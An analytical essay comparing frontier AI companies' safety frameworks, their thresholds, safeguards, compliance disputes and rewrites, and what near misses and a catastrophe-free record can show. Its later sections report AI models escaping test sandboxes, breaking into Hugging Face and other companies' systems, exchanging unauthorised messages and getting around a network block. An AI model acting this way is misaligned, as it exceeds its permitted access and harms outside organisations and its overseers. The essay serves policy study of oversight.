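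The first difference on automated AI research is whether a company's framework covers it at all. METR's list of threat models includes it for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. For xAI and Naver, the list instead includes loss of control, which could overlap with automated AI research. It includes neither risk for Meta, G42 or Cohere. Meta's omission matters most for a regulator because Meta trains some of the largest models in this group.

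Anthropic now has the most detailed definition. Its threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. To show the second, Anthropic would look for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the growth. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined growth is ninefold, and Anthropic would look for roughly 81-fold growth in one year. Testing one model can't establish this acceleration, and separating the effect of automation from that of a bigger budget would take judgement. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of the same kind, based on the pace of AI progress, and report that it covers the wording of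 all three leading companies.

### Risk compared with what?

The frameworks also differ in what they compare a risk with, and this affects every domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways of judging whether a risk is acceptable. A company can compare it with a fixed point in the past, or it can ask how much its model adds to the risk that already exists. The fixed comparison is clear, but it could hold a company back while less careful competitors carry on. The marginal comparison avoids that problem but permits what the Forum calls "risk creep". If five developers in turn each release a model that adds a tenth to the risk existing at the time, the total rises by about 61%.

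All three leading companies take their competitors into account in some way. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI uses the idea of marginal risk to include competitors' conduct in its assessments, and that Google DeepMind warns its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations offer similar protection. Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations because it sees safety as a collective action problem, in which a company that pauses alone may let the least careful developers set the pace.

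The frameworks are harder to use as experiments because their rules create spillover between companies. If a competitor weakened its protections, Anthropic's conditional commitments might stop applying and OpenAI might judge the same model less risky, even if neither company had changed its policy.

### Safeguards and the people who decide

Once a model crosses a threshold, most frameworks require the company to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's survey shows that the standards for this judgment are similar. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harm, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A tester could not find a safeguard that met one of these standards and clearly failed another.

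Meta has a more distinctive rule, which bases a model's risk rating on how the company plans to release it, whether through closed deployment, a limited release or publication of the weights. This is sensible because a company cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, and Meta is one of the companies that publishes them.

Anthropic is more specific about the safeguards themselves. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve classifiers at least as robust as its first set, controls on which trusted users are exempt from them, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. For new weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which would make theft difficult even for very capable attackers. For its own models, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones,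 applied to more uses. A regulator who copied the recommendations would therefore adopt rules that Anthropic has not committed to follow on its own.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal safeguards have recently become more similar. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that since the Hugging Face break-in, the company has trained frontier models without live internet access and monitored all internal uses that involve tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work once its models reach the threshold for automated research, and to use AI to search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour.

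Both companies also increasingly rely on arguments instead of fixed lists of measures. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that certain harms are unlikely. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could therefore have the same rule but apply very different standards, and an outsider could not tell from the documents.

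METR found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, but those measures vary considerably. When Stelling and colleagues scored the same companies, the typical framework scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, though G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

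The leading companies divide responsibility differently. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. Its August 2026 report also includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which approves the threat models and makes recommendations about the remaining risk that others in the company can overrule. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee decisions. These may be real differences in who holds power, but the documents give too little detail for a regulator to classify most companies.

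### Why the frameworks look alike

The frameworks share sources. METR helped with Anthropic's first policy, and OpenAI acknowledges in its governance framework that its approach draws on METR's proposal. METR has since written sample frameworks, including one for companies whose models are behind the frontier, and it offers to help developers exploring such a policy. It says the samples are illustrative and not recommendations, but a company writing its first framework may well use them as a template.

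The Seoul commitments then gave sixteen companies the same outline, and most of the twelve frameworks appeared after that. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also discuss threats with each other and publish shared accounts of how to set thresholds. The Forum reports that every member covers at least two of three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. New laws in California and the European Union also require frameworks, which adds to the pressure to converge.

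Some of the similarity would probably have arisen even without copying. The companies worry about the same dangers, consult some of the same experts and, according to the Forum, also drew on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security. It's hard to separate these causes from copying. But METR's nine elements closely follow the questions it put to developers in 2023, and the first companies adopted this structure before they had much experience of whether it worked. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the companies tested alternatives and found this design best.

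Policies that follow a common template are not independent trials. A regulator cannot learn from these companies whether a shared element works, because all of them have it. All twelve have deployment safeguards, for example, so comparing them cannot show what happens without any.

The other limit is that agreement between the companies counts for less than it seems to. Suppose that n companies each estimate where a threshold should be, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ because they use the same template and advisers. If the errors are equally large, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

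n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the twelve companies' choices are uncorrelated, they count as 12 independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.2 the number falls to 3.75, and with 0.5 it is 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but if it is even moderate, twelve companies agreeing on a threshold would be about as much evidence as two or three independent opinions.

The most serious result is that the frameworks share blind spots. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks, because they concentrated on standard categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. If the template leaves out a danger, nearly all the companies that use it will miss that danger, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

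### What scores of the documents can show

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published the most detailed scores of the frameworks in December 2025. They turned their comparison with older industries into 65 weighted criteria and scored every company on each one. Each of the 780 scores came with a supporting quotation, reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

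They also calculated a composite from the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which came to 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median company | Composite of the best elements |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The composite is the best evidence that the frameworks differ usefully. It scores 20 points higher than Anthropic, the top-scoring company, so other companies had good provisions that Anthropic lacked. The gap is widest in governance, where Stelling and colleagues think companies can borrow established practice from other industries. A regulator could use the composite to find the strongest existing version of each rule. But its provisions come from different companies, and a company that adopted all of them might find some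 expensive or hard to combine.

Even the composite misses almost half the available marks, and every company shares some weaknesses. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Comparing the twelve frameworks cannot help a regulator tell good approaches from bad ones in areas where all of them are weak.

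Stelling and colleagues note that a company's conduct may not match its promises, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that the scoring involved judgement. They also found that companies had weakened some commitments between versions without explaining why, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company learned something or gave way to pressure. Their scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's 34% is weak evidence about its current policy.

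The larger problem is that a higher score isn't evidence of lower risk. A company could gain marks by appointing a risk officer and publishing an audit plan while its filters failed, and a company with a thin document could have excellent security. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes seven criteria graded from A to F, addresses this problem more directly than most. To get a high grade on credibility, a company needs to explain how its measures would keep risk acceptable and have evidence that they do. According to the paper, scientific evidence will often not exist yet, and expert agreement is a weaker substitute. The rubric gives all seven criteria equal weight, although the paper describes them as unlikely to be equally important. Different weights could change the ranking.

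The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators in six domains and covers many safety practices besides frameworks. That makes it more useful for judging which company is more careful overall, but less useful for learning which policy works, because a good grade might reflect something unrelated to the framework.

Scorecards may also reduce the variety they measure. The rubric's public grades are meant to start a race to the top, in which companies copy the provisions that earn the best marks. This would probably improve the documents and might make the companies safer. But it would also leave regulators with fewer differences to study, and companies would converge on the provisions graders value before anyone had shown that those provisions reduce risk.

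### Would the differences change a decision?

The frameworks differ mostly in wording and detail on models that could help people make known biological weapons. A company following Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's or Microsoft's framework would probably impose similar misuse filters and protect the weights before releasing a model that could coach a novice. The frameworks' general standards for safeguards also differ little, and all are so loose that the companies' judgement matters more than the wording.

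The frameworks offer real alternatives in other areas. OpenAI requires protection during development for a model that can attack well-defended systems by itself, while Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Meta considers how a model will be released when it rates the model. Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. For oversight, Anthropic has a compliance officer and outside review, and OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee.

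But a regulator would have trouble learning from even these. Usually only one or two companies have taken each option, and several of them changed their rules in 2026. Their models, customers and security also differ. Comparing the leading companies can't show whether thresholds and safeguards are the right design at all, because they have all adopted it.

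## Did companies follow their frameworks, and why did they rewrite them?

The few real differences between the frameworks are useful to a regulator only if the companies follow their frameworks. Since May 2025, several models have approached or crossed a capability threshold, so outsiders can now compare what the companies wrote with what they did.

### What happened when models neared a threshold

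| Date | Company | Rating | What the company did | Did its framework call for this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unsure whether models had passed the weapons threshold | Switched on its AI Safety Level 3 protections | Yes |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High in biology | Added safeguards before release | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards | Yes, but critics say it left out a required part |
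| By April 2026 | Anthropic | None, as it has no cyber threshold | Limited access to its Mythos models | No |
| August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity | Paused some work on Astra, tightened security and limited its cyber abilities at release | Partly |

In biology, the companies' actions closely matched their written rules. Anthropic (2026) writes that it developed its classifiers to comply with its own standard. OpenAI took similar steps soon afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold. They included wider testing, help from outside experts and tighter security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, its first model rated High in biology. Because the two companies added broadly similar protections within about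 two months of each other, a regulator has almost no difference between them to study.

Rating a model took judgement even where the tests were good. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI still had to decide that success on these few was enough.

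Some of OpenAI's actions that summer responded to the rating and others to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development because its framework required it to. From 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. It also immediately stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. The company cites both the rating and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

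It is less clear whether OpenAI fully followed its framework. Under the April 2025 version, staff must halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI was still planning the update, and some training of Astra was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra Critical, that it specified the safeguards in its August posts, and that an expectation is not a promise. On 1 September it rated the model Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient. Two days later it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

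Anthropic restricted its strongest cyber models, giving selected organisations access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, although its policy has had no cyber category since February 2026. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes further steps outside the policy. After its models reached real systems during evaluations, Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

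Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing into a scheme with three tiers of access in October. Anthropic tested the safeguards by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack tasks. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest approved tier they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

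Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's limits on Astra to Anthropic's on Mythos. The two companies had similar restrictions even though OpenAI's framework has a Critical cyber threshold and Anthropic's has no cyber threshold. A regulator who read only the frameworks would expect a difference in conduct that is hard to find. The missing threshold may still matter later, because Anthropic can loosen its limits without having to show that it meets any written standard for cyber risk.

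OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after 20 September, when a model in training got around a network block, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI was responding to a model's behavior, whereas the capability thresholds concern what a model could do.

### Disputes over compliance

Outsiders have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own rules. Gallagher describes the cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to the companies' policies and violations of them. Because a watchdog looks for failures, these cases are weak evidence of how often companies comply.

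The OpenAI dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report conceded that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and it had meant to require safeguards against misalignment only for models that can also work alone for long periods. It says it has no robust way to test for that ability. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

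The text mostly supports the critics. In the entry for High cyber ability, the list of safeguards includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention long-range autonomy. Autonomy appears in the description of the risk, as something that could make a High model more dangerous. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards for a model rated High in any category, but only as a potential response. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it makes a safeguard depend on an ability that nobody can yet measure well.

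In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a slower reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later said that Google had done additional evaluations, which confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That's plausible but unconfirmed, and if Google did run the extra evaluations, it may only have failed to disclose them.

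xAI's rule was the easiest to check. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that acts by itself, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. A single score just under a limit may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would see if a company had trained a model until it passed.

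All three replies were about when a rule applies, and no independent body could settle that question before release. There is also a dispute about staffing. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

When companies only partly follow their frameworks, comparing those frameworks can make a rule look less effective than it is. Suppose a safeguard prevents 60% of incidents where staff apply it. Company A's framework requires the safeguard, but A applies it in only two-thirds of cases. Company B's framework doesn't mention it, but B applies it in a third of cases anyway. If each company would otherwise have had 100 incidents, A has 60 and B has 80. A regulator who compared the companies by framework would conclude that the rule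 cuts incidents by 25%, although the safeguard cuts them by 60% where staff apply it.

### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and its provision on rivals

A company may rewrite its framework because it has learned something or because a rule had become inconvenient. A change that comes from learning should address something that went wrong and make sense even for a company without competitors.

Parts of OpenAI's April 2025 version pass this test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the rewrite focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthens the requirements for safeguards. The framework adds that more frequent releases called for more automated testing. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in its work. It says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track, and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards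 parallel Anthropic's. These notes are direct evidence of companies borrowing from one another, which researchers have found hard to establish for American states. But OpenAI does not claim that the borrowed parts had reduced risk at Meta or Anthropic.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It had decided to track only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it judged that persuasion did not qualify. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) found the argument unconvincing. He accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI. The company cited no test showing that the risk was low. In 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it introduced to explain how its practices fit new laws in California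 and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Legal duties are therefore a likelier reason for this than new evidence.

The provision on rivals attracted more attention. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another company had already released a similar one, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This comparison overstates the change, because the new version's ratings describe a model's abilities, and safeguards must still reduce the risk before release.

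Under the provision, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent a secret race to the bottom but allow a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's protection stood at 80 on some scale and the rival's at 20, OpenAI could cut its own to 21 and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk is also easiest to meet when the rival's release has already created most of the risk. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this provision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the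 baseline risk from other companies' models, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this publicly.

OpenAI offered no evidence that a rival's conduct had made its earlier rules unworkable. The Decoder noted that the rewrite came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called for outside audits and a public record of security incidents, which would help outsiders judge whether the safeguards work. The provision is explicitly about competition, so it fails the test, though a company without rivals might well have made many of the other changes.

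### Anthropic's report on its own policy

Anthropic's February 2026 post announcing version 3.0 of its policy is the closest thing to a reported result from any framework. It lists what the company had hoped the first version would achieve and which of those hopes came true.

Anthropic wanted the policy to act as an "internal forcing function", so that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It says this worked, and cites the classifiers it built to comply with AI Safety Level 3. The claim has some weight because Anthropic's staff saw how the decisions were made. But nobody knows what Anthropic would have built without the policy, and it had other reasons to keep its models from helping people make weapons.

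The same rule also created pressure in the other direction. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, and the company did apply the stricter protections when it was unsure about its models. But the pressure matters for anyone writing a rule that requires a company to stop when its own tests give a certain result.

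Anthropic's strongest result is that its level 3 protections were feasible at reasonable cost, because they have been running since May 2025. The company adds that this may not hold at higher levels, where the measures in its old policy might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic had hoped for a race to the top, in which its policy would lead others to adopt their own. As evidence of this, it cites similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, classifiers against biological weapons at some other companies, and new laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's note about Anthropic's reports supports part of this, and it comes from a competitor. These examples concern the policy's influence, however, and if the policy spread because it was prominent and came first, its spread is not evidence that it reduces risk.

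Anthropic says its hopes for consensus about risk mostly failed. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded other companies and governments to act. Instead, its staff could not say for certain whether models had crossed the thresholds, and a company that is unsure cannot make a strong case to others. This negative result is useful because many of the frameworks use similar thresholds.

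The problem may be worse in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI at first could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity but reached a firm conclusion less than four weeks later, partly because testers can watch a model break into real software. A comparable test in biology would require novices to do months of laboratory work, and Anthropic found that stronger models arrive before such trials end. A regulator could reasonably conclude that one kind of threshold won't suit both risks.

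Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protection against the most capable states. It reports that US federal action has moved slowly and that US policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A better-written framework would probably have made little difference to these political developments.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic gives three reasons for version 3.0: unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level requirements that are very hard for one company to meet alone. It chose not to define those requirements loosely enough to comply easily, because it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and replaced some hard commitments with public goals. It also promised risk reports every three to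 six months, with outside review in some cases.

Only one of the three reasons, unclear thresholds, comes from Anthropic's experience of running the policy. The natural remedy for unclear thresholds is to improve the tests, or to require a company to show that its model is safe. Unclear thresholds make a strict pledge harder to keep, since a company might stop work over a false alarm, but they don't explain why the remaining pledges should depend on competitors. Anthropic had also never paused under the pledge, so it had no bad result to learn from. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

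Anthropic worries that if one company pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. This concern is serious, and Google DeepMind likewise warns that its own protections are not enough by themselves. Anterola and colleagues draw a different lesson from these statements. They argue that one company's weaker or less verifiable rules put pressure on the others to match them, so all companies need a common minimum.

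Gallagher thinks version 3.0 confirms Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 prediction that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They also value the new reports, although these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The evidence suggests that Anthropic did learn something about thresholds, but that competition and politics better explain why it dropped the pledge.

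Critics also object that Anthropic now has two sets of rules. Shortly before California's law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as one of the ways it meets the law's requirements. The framework defines levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed policy remains voluntary, so the company can revise it without legal consequences. The document that regulators can enforce therefore contains less information about what Anthropic does than the one they can't.

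One part of version 3.0 is closer to an experiment than anything in the old policy. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for getting around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would find at least as much as all the outsiders in its reward programme. It said it had only moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the rewards it had offered between April and September. Anthropic graded itself, but it had chosen the measure beforehand, so it couldn't pick a flattering one after seeing the result.

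Anthropic has replaced later versions of its policy faster. The first lasted almost thirteen months, while the company went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in about five. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also lists changes to how the company redacts and reviews such reports. Frequent revision may well be sensible when models change this fast, but a year of Anthropic's results now covers several different policies.

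### OpenAI's second rewrite

OpenAI's current rewrite looks more like learning. The company told reporters that its standards had to tighten as models grew more capable and that the changes were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought riskiest, such as internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

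By November, OpenAI was describing the break-in as proof that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI changed the part that had failed, which took time and computing power that competitors didn't have to spend. Lawmakers and the press were also watching by then, so public pressure probably played a part. But the lesson came from an accident at one company, not from a comparison of two policies.

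### Comparing companies that react to each other

When companies set their rules partly in response to rivals, a regulator cannot treat one company's change as separate from the other's. Suppose that each company's strictness is the sum of its own caution and half of its rival's strictness:

S₁ = C₁ + ½S₂ and S₂ = C₂ + ½S₁

If company 1's caution is 30 and company 2's is 15, their strictness settles at 50 and 40. The policies differ by 10 while the companies' caution differs by 15, so the companies look more alike on paper than they are. Now suppose company 2's caution falls to zero. Its strictness drops to 20, and company 1's drops to 40 even though company 1's caution hasn't changed. If company 1's models then cause more harm, a regulator may blame its weaker policy, when some of the harm may come from people who learned their methods on company 2's unprotected model.

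Companies also tend to rewrite their rules when their models are becoming dangerous, which makes the effects of the new rules hard to measure. Anthropic dropped its pledge after its models had approached its thresholds, and OpenAI began its second rewrite as Astra neared the Critical level. Stronger models are likely to cause more incidents under any policy. An evaluator who counted Anthropic's incidents before and after February 2026 could not separate the effect of the looser policy from that of the stronger models, and a similar count at OpenAI might make its stricter rules look harmful.

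Changes that a company makes to meet a legal deadline are easier to study, because the date doesn't depend on how dangerous its models are or what its rivals have just done. But Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to their legal deadlines with separate compliance documents. The rules for when a model needs more protection are mostly in the voluntary policies, which each company rewrites when it chooses.

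## What can be learned when no catastrophe has happened?

The most direct way to find out which framework reduces the risk of catastrophe would be to compare the number of catastrophes at companies with different frameworks. So far, no company has had one. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, and almost no evidence about which framework is better.

### What a clean record rules out

Let λ be the average developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. If catastrophes occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is about e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. That leaves an upper limit:

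e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves.

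If twelve developers had each worked under a framework for two and a half years, they would have 30 developer-years between them, which is roughly the real total. The upper limit on the rate of catastrophe would then be 3/30, or 10% a year for each developer.

| True yearly risk per developer | Chance of no catastrophe in 30 developer-years | Average wait for a catastrophe among twelve developers |
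|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10 months |
| 5% | 22% | 20 months |
| 1% | 74% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 97% | 83 years |

The clean record is good evidence against a risk of 10%, but a limit of 10% is not very reassuring. A regulator would want to treat risks of 1% and 0.1% very differently, but the record hardly helps to distinguish them, because a clean record is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

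With so little data, an estimate of the risk depends mostly on what the person making it believed beforehand. Suppose one expert expects a 5% risk of catastrophe per developer-year, as firmly as if she had seen one catastrophe in 20 developer-years. Another expects 0.1%, as firmly as if he had seen one in 1,000. After 30 developer-years without a catastrophe, her estimate falls to 1/50, or 2%, while his is 1/1,030, still about 0.1%. The ratio between their estimates has shrunk from 50 to about 20.

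Starting from a supposedly neutral position doesn't solve the problem, because different neutral positions give different estimates. Treating every rate as equally likely at the outset gives an estimate of 3.3% a year, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 1.7%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends openly using all the available information instead. It also warns that a cautious upper limit can mislead people who use it in later calculations. For example, anyone who took 10% as the best estimate for each of twelve developers would predict more than one catastrophe a year.

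Comparing two frameworks takes far more data than limiting a single rate. Suppose that one framework leads to a 1% yearly risk and another to 0.5%. A study has 80% power if it would detect that difference four times out of five. With the usual 5% standard for false alarms, the number of developer-years needed under each framework is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 4,700

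With six companies under each framework, that would take almost 800 years, and about 70 catastrophes would have happened by the end. Christiano thought a very good policy might reduce the risk tenfold. Detecting even that reduction, say from 1% to 0.1%, would take about 1,000 developer-years under each framework, or more than 170 years.

Zero events in one group can still be informative if the comparison group had some. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that a trial with no harm among treated patients and a moderate number of cases among the others is clear evidence that the treatment protects people. But no group of AI developers has had a catastrophe, so the ratio of their risks could be almost anything.

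This assumes that the risk stays constant, which it almost certainly does not. If stronger models doubled the risk every year, next year would carry more risk than all previous years combined. Better safeguards could also lower the risk. Either way, the 30 developer-years mostly cover models that companies have since replaced.

### The break-ins of 2026

Since catastrophes are too rare to count, regulators could study near misses, in which a safeguard fails or a model acts without authorisation but the harm falls short of catastrophe. Several occurred in 2026, and in most of them a model taking a cybersecurity test reached the real internet and broke into another organisation's computers.

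| Case | Did a framework threshold cover it? | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Not clearly | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI traced it to its own models days later | Monitoring of tests, stronger isolation, clearer rules on who can stop a run |
| Anthropic: four incidents in an outside firm's tests, from January 2026 | No | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement | Tests paused, live monitoring, new conditions for outside testers |
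| Google: Gemini enters three companies' systems, May 2026 | Probably not | A newspaper report in September | The outside firm changed its testing process |
| Anthropic: weapons filters off for contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Yes | Anthropic's own risk report in August 2026 | The gap ended in April 2026 |

The models in the Hugging Face case were looking for the answers to a very hard test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model the company never planned to release did most of the searching. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

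OpenAI's framework calls for tests like this. It requires safeguards for release, for large-scale use inside the company and, if a model is rated Critical, for development. A test of an unreleased model fits none of these well, because OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until Astra in September. A week after it first announced its role in the break-in, OpenAI (2026) promised to take the findings to the committees that oversee the framework, so it later treated the event as relevant to the framework.

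Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. An alert at OpenAI led staff to the models three days later. But in late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The security staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its other internal work, but not these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August, after the investigation, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

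Outside investigators could not examine those missed warnings in full. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI for information about what happened in May and June.

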